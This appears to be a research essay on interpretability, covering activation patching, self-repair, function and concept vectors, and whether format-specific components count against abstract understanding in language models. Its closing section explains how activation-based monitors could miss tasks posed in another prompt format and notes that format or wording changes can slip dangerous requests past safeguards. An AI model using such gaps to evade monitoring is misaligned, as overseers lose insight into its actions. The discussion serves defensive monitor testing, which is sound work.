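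Real results may not fit any of these patterns. For example, a patch might transfer well even though the cosine is near zero if later layers respond to several directions in the same way.

Two tasks are also too few for a convincing comparison of directions. After the subtraction, the antonym and synonym vectors in each format are exact opposites, so each pair of formats has only one independent cosine. A high cosine could come from anything that distinguishes antonyms from synonyms in both formats, such as antonyms being more common words. With more tasks, such coincidences would be less likely, and the researcher could fit a map between formats on some tasks and test it on others.

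### What a null result can mean

If removing a head doesn't hurt performance, or a patch from another format has no effect, the formats may have separate representations, but there are several other explanations.

One is self-repair, in which later layers partly compensate for the removal of an earlier one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's original answer. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer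 that directly contributed 10 points to the score might lower it by only about 3.

Self-repair could make a shared head look format-specific. If a model has a backup for the head in multiple-choice questions but not in open-ended ones, removing the head will lower accuracy only on open-ended questions. To check for this, a researcher can fix the later components' activations at their values from the intact run, so that they can't compensate, or remove the suspected backup as well.

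Steering can fail for a related reason. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, so if the two outputs are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, where researchers usually add function vectors. The correction grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, colons and opening brackets were among the tokens with the most corrections, and most of the experiments on question type record or patch activity at these tokens.

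Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why steering needs such strong vectors. They studied the layers' own outputs, so it's unclear whether a model corrects a vector from another format more than one from the same format. If it does, a vector from another format could fail even though later layers could have used it. Measuring how much of each vector remains a few layers later would show whether this happens.

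The representation could also be nonlinear. Suppose a head adds $u$ for antonyms and $-u$ for synonyms in English, but the reverse in French. The model can recover the task by combining the head's output with information about the language. But averaging the head's output over both languages would give zero for each task, and a classifier trained on English would be wrong on every French prompt. A transfer rate well below the control can indicate such a representation, and a nonlinear classifier that also receives the language could detect it.

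The patch may also be at the wrong token, such as the final bracket of a multiple-choice prompt, where it may come too late to affect which option the model chooses. Patching the query word, the line breaks and the last token separately would show whether the position is the problem.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that patched activity may be incompatible with its new context, or that the behaviour may depend on activity spread more widely than the patch. Incompatibility is a particular concern between formats because, according to work cited in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), patching results include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and the inserted activity, and activity from another format is usually further away. Moving only the difference between tasks reduces this problem, but patching a few directions can sometimes change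 the answer through a normally dormant pathway. Researchers disagree about how common this is.

A null result is most informative when the same kind of patch, at the same layer and token, works with activity from the receiving format. For example, activity from open-ended prompts had almost no effect when patched into multiple-choice prompts. If activity from other multiple-choice prompts has a large effect there, the formats probably differ in something that matters. If it also has almost no effect, the experiment couldn't have detected transfer.

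## What format-specific components imply about abstract understanding

If a model really understands "give the opposite", one might expect it to have a single grasp of the task, rather than one for open-ended questions and another for lettered options. The finding that function vectors from these two formats are nearly orthogonal can therefore look like evidence against understanding. The sceptical argument has three premises:

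1. To understand a task abstractly, a model must represent it in the same way in every format.
2. That representation must be what produces the model's answers.
3. The components that produce answers in few-shot prompts are format-specific.

If all three are true, success on few-shot prompts doesn't depend on abstract understanding. Opiełka and colleagues (2026) more cautiously suggest that success on such tasks may not require a model's most abstract representations, or may not rely mainly on them. This leaves open the possibility that a model understands a task abstractly but answers by other means.

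### Where the demand for a single representation comes from

The first premise has a long history in cognitive science. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that mental abilities come in related groups, a property they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. By contrast, someone who learned a language from a phrase book could memorize a sentence about a cat on a mat and still not know how to say that it's raining. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by arguing that the two thoughts about John have the same parts, and that each part contributes about the same thing wherever it occurs. If "opposite" is such a part, a model with separate antonym components for each format would resemble the phrase-book learner.

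This stretches their argument somewhat. They compared thoughts with the same structure and different contents, not one task posed in different ways. They also excluded vocabulary, since a person can learn the word "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer". Antonym pairs are partly vocabulary, so a model that knows the opposite of "hot" but not of "salty" wouldn't be unsystematic in their sense. A model that could give the opposite of "salty" in one format but not in another would be a better example of unsystematic behavior.

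Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) supports the premise more directly. In Gentner's theory, an analogy carries relations from one domain to another and leaves behind most of the objects' attributes. When people compare the hydrogen atom to the solar system, they infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. Similarly, 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Gentner assumed that the relation is identical in both domains. If the two relations only had to be similar, one would have to explain their similarity by the similarity of their components, and so on without end.

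### Representations that adapt to the format

A concept can be abstract without staying the same in every respect. Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*, illustrate this with the word "on". One can check whether a plate is on a table by looking at the space above the table, but the same check would fail for a picture on a wall or a person on a train. They think it's implausible that people have entirely separate representations for these cases and propose a single concept that is abstract enough to adapt to each. Opiełka and colleagues infer from this view that a concept like "antonym" should function identically in every format. But if "on" adapts to tables, walls and trains, one could equally expect "antonym" to adapt to open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

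The other two sources also allow for format-specific components. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a good book is good to read, while a good rest leaves one refreshed. They suggest that "good" has one meaning, with a variable for whatever interest people have in the thing. Gentner avoids the endless regress by assuming that similar relations have some identical components. Two function vectors with a small common part and a large format-specific part could meet that standard. An equivariant representation might also be enough, because a fixed rule for converting one format's version into another's would let the model apply what it knows in one format to the other.

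Any system that answers in a particular format needs some parts specific to that format. A student who ticks a box and a student who says the answer aloud use different muscles, but that doesn't mean they understood the question differently. Similarly, the antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku used a largely shared operation across languages, followed by a language-specific output.

Even if all of this holds in principle, it may not describe the models. It's still unclear whether function vectors are strictly equivariant, and the one that mostly promoted an opening bracket hardly looks like "antonym" adapted to a new setting. The function vector heads also lie in similar layers to the concept heads and aren't confined to the end of the model, where one would expect most of the output formatting.

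The first premise is still too strong. A more reasonable version is that some part of the representation, or a rule connecting its versions, must carry over between formats. There is fairly good evidence that this happens when the language or wording changes, but whether it happens with multiple-choice prompts is an open question.

### Understanding as what the model computes

One could also reject the first premise by denying that understanding depends on how a model represents a task. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, distinguished four "nearly independent" levels for describing the nervous system, including what it computes, which algorithms it uses and how the hardware carries them out. His book *Vision* (1982) has three levels: computational, algorithmic and implementation. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the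 era of advanced neural networks?*, repeat Marr's example of bird flight, which one can explain by the aerodynamics of lift or by feathers and muscles. They argue that symbolic systems, such as logic and grammar, describe the problems that minds and networks solve, while neural networks may better describe how they solve them.

In that case, "the model understands antonyms" could be a claim about the computational level. Two separate mechanisms that both turn "hot" into "cold" compute the same relation, so it wouldn't matter that they use different attention heads.

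However, this doesn't explain systematicity. If separate mechanisms happened to give the same answers in two formats, we would have little reason to expect the right answer in a third. A shared representation would give us a reason. This is probably the best argument for caring about internal representations, because it connects them to how a model will behave on untested prompts.

Griffiths and colleagues also argue that we can't tell from behaviour alone which algorithm produced it, because neural networks now produce behaviour that researchers once took as evidence of symbols in the human mind.

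If understanding is a matter of what a model computes, its answers should at least be reliable across formats. Griffiths and colleagues write that current models aren't extremely sensitive to wording or formatting, but that changes in capitalization, spelling or tone can lead them to respond unsafely to dangerous requests. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) found much greater sensitivity in two small models. The models had to identify the scope of a negation, the part of the sentence it affects, from prompts with ten examples and no instruction. The table shows each answer format, with the answer for "I do not call customer service often", and the models' accuracy on the whole test set.

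| Form of the answer | Example | GPT-J 6B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the words | not call customer service often | 56.9% | 76.0% |
| Put brackets in the sentence | I do not [call customer service often]. | 22.6% | 69.8% |
| Give the last word of the scope | often | 24.5% | 32.6% |
| Mark each token with 0 or 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A heuristic baseline scored 56–57% in every format, so only Qwen's first two results were clearly better than a shortcut.

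Qwen's drop from 76.0% to 32.6% looks like a failure of systematicity, since anyone who can copy out the scope can also find its last word, but the model may have failed to infer the task from the examples rather than failed to understand negation. An example whose answer is "often" also fits rules such as "give the last word of the sentence" or "give the adverb". The list of zeros and ones also requires the model to keep count of the tokens, which has nothing to do with negation. The results show that a concept can seem present in one answer format and absent in another, but they don't show which result better reflects what the model understands.

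### Recognizing a relation and using it

The second premise requires the abstract representation to produce the answers, but a model can recognize a task and still fail at it. In a 2025 preprint, Opiełka and colleagues compared 168 open-ended prompts that a model answered correctly with 132 that it got wrong. The model sometimes formed the right concept vector even when its answer was wrong. They suggest that the model may have been uncertain about the specific word, or that the right answer was ambiguous. Similarly, a person may know that a question asks for the opposite of "salty" and still not think of a word, and few would say that this person doesn't understand what an opposite is.

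A representation can also contribute to an answer without directly producing it. For example, concept heads could detect the task for function vector heads, or they could matter mainly when a prompt contains conflicting cues.

The sceptic's conclusion, though, is about what explains the model's success, and an abstract representation can't explain that success unless the model uses it. In the 2025 preprint, adding concept vectors to prompts without examples gave only 14% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with about 50% and 58% for function vectors.

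A model can also succeed without using the relation being tested. Hill and colleagues trained small networks on visual puzzles. One row of panels showed a relation, such as a steady increase in the number of shapes, and the network had to pick one of four panels to continue the same relation in a second row, for instance in the colour of lines. When the wrong options were random, a network trained without the first row still answered 97% of the puzzles correctly, so it must have found a shortcut in the second row and the options. When each wrong option fit some other relation, a network without the first row got only 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

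Networks trained with these harder options also did better on new combinations, such as transferring a relation from shape size to line colour when they had practised with both but never made that transfer. They scored 83% on the harder test questions, compared with 58% for networks trained with random options. Their internal activity also separated the relations somewhat more clearly, with an average distance of 5.2 instead of 4.4, although the standard deviations were around 2. This fits the idea that more abstract representations help a network generalize, but the training could have improved abstraction and generalization independently.

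The sceptic is right that an unused representation wouldn't help, but the argument uses "produce" in two senses. In the second premise, the word should include indirect contributions. If function vector heads depend on concept heads, both contribute to the answers. Activation patching, the main source of evidence for the third premise, can miss indirect contributions. Pinier and colleagues found that removing concept heads reduced accuracy, but this doesn't settle whether those heads contribute indirectly.

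### How much of the evidence depends on the method

"Format-specific" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a component's activity differs between formats or that nothing useful in its activity transfers between them. The sceptical argument depends on the second meaning, but most of the evidence supports only the first. Patching activity from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended ones still helped considerably, and Opiełka and colleagues accept that function vectors contain some abstract information about the task.

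The amount of sharing also depends on how researchers select components. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, instructions and examples share few function vector heads but most lexical task heads.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, faced a similar problem when comparing tasks. They found circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half of the tasks involved the form of language, such as grammar, and half involved abilities such as reasoning and world knowledge. The circuits for the first group overlapped little with one another, so the form of language didn't seem to have a single set of components. But these circuits performed one another's tasks better than they performed tasks from the second group, which suggests that they may share some mechanisms. The conclusion therefore depends on whether one counts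 the connections that circuits have in common or tests what the circuits can do.

The sceptic's best reply is that methods that find shared signals are often designed to find them. Researchers choose concept heads because their activity is stable across formats, and lexical task heads because their output includes words for the task. Opiełka and colleagues also found that function vectors and concept vectors are orthogonal even within one format. If both contained the same abstract information in the same direction, they should overlap. The function vector could still contain that information in another direction, since different heads can represent the same thing differently.

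The third premise therefore holds in a limited form. The heads with the largest measured effects either differ or behave very differently between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, while much more is shared across languages or reworded templates. The argument might apply to a model that answers both open-ended and multiple-choice questions, but the evidence doesn't support extending it to few-shot success in general.

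### From shared components to understanding

Conversely, if a model uses the same components for a task in several formats, that does not prove that it has one representation of the task or understands it abstractly.

A model can engage a shared circuit and still get the answer wrong. De Varda and colleagues found that arithmetic problems written in words were more likely to be solved when they engaged the circuit for digits, but many were still answered incorrectly. When a model gave the wrong letter on a multiple-choice question, its select-and-copy heads had often still picked out the right option. If understanding includes being able to use what one knows, finding that a model uses the right circuit isn't enough to show that it understands.

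The shared components may also do something too general to count as understanding the task. Induction heads, for example, work the same way whether the prompt is about antonyms, chemistry or random letters, so they could appear in the circuits for many formats without representing any of the tasks. Circuits can also share components because their prompts have the same format, which probably explains the overlap between Li and Subramani's multiple-choice circuits for colours and science.

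Griffiths and colleagues mention a well-known circuit that completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of its components detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name. Small changes in syntax can break the circuit, even though components of this kind are often modular and circuits can reappear in other tasks and languages. Finding familiar components in a new format therefore doesn't guarantee that they will work together in the same way.

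The argument would be more convincing if the shared components carried information about the particular task and controlled the answer. Patching between antonym and synonym prompts in different formats could show this, but it would cover only part of what people usually mean by understanding. Someone who understands opposites can also judge whether two words are opposites, explain why, and recognize that "hot" must be the opposite of "cold" if "cold" is the opposite of "hot". Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about related abilities applies here too. Transfer across formats is one of the abilities that should come with understanding, but a model could have it without the others.

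### What a monitor could miss

Format dependence matters for anyone who uses a model's internal activity to monitor what it is doing, even if the philosophical question stays unresolved. A monitor that detects a task in one prompt format may miss it in another. Davidson and colleagues expect this problem in realistic settings, such as prompts that combine several kinds of examples, role-play prompts, and deliberately disguised tasks. A user who wanted to avoid detection could try different formats.

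Suppose a monitor compares the model's activity with a function vector from open-ended antonym prompts and raises an alarm when the cosine similarity is above 0.5. In Llama 3.1 70B, it would probably miss multiple-choice antonym questions, because their vectors are nearly orthogonal to the open-ended ones. A monitor built from multiple-choice antonym prompts would probably also raise the alarm for multiple-choice plurals and translations, because the vectors for all three multiple-choice tasks are nearly the same.

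Concept vectors might work better, since they group prompts by concept across formats. But they may reflect what a prompt contains better than they predict what the model will do. When a prompt mixes antonyms with translations, the model can translate even though its activity also carries some signal for antonyms. A monitor based on concept vectors could then report the wrong task. Function vectors are more closely tied to the answer. Which error matters more depends on whether the monitor is meant to screen requests or predict outputs.

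Davidson and colleagues inferred the difficulty from vectors that steered the model less effectively outside the kind of prompt they came from. They didn't build a monitor, and they tested simple tasks in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. A vector that steers badly in a new format might still be good enough to detect the task there, especially if the monitor first subtracts the format's average activity. The safest way to find out is to test a monitor on formats left out of its training data, including multiple choice, where existing evidence suggests it is most likely to fail.
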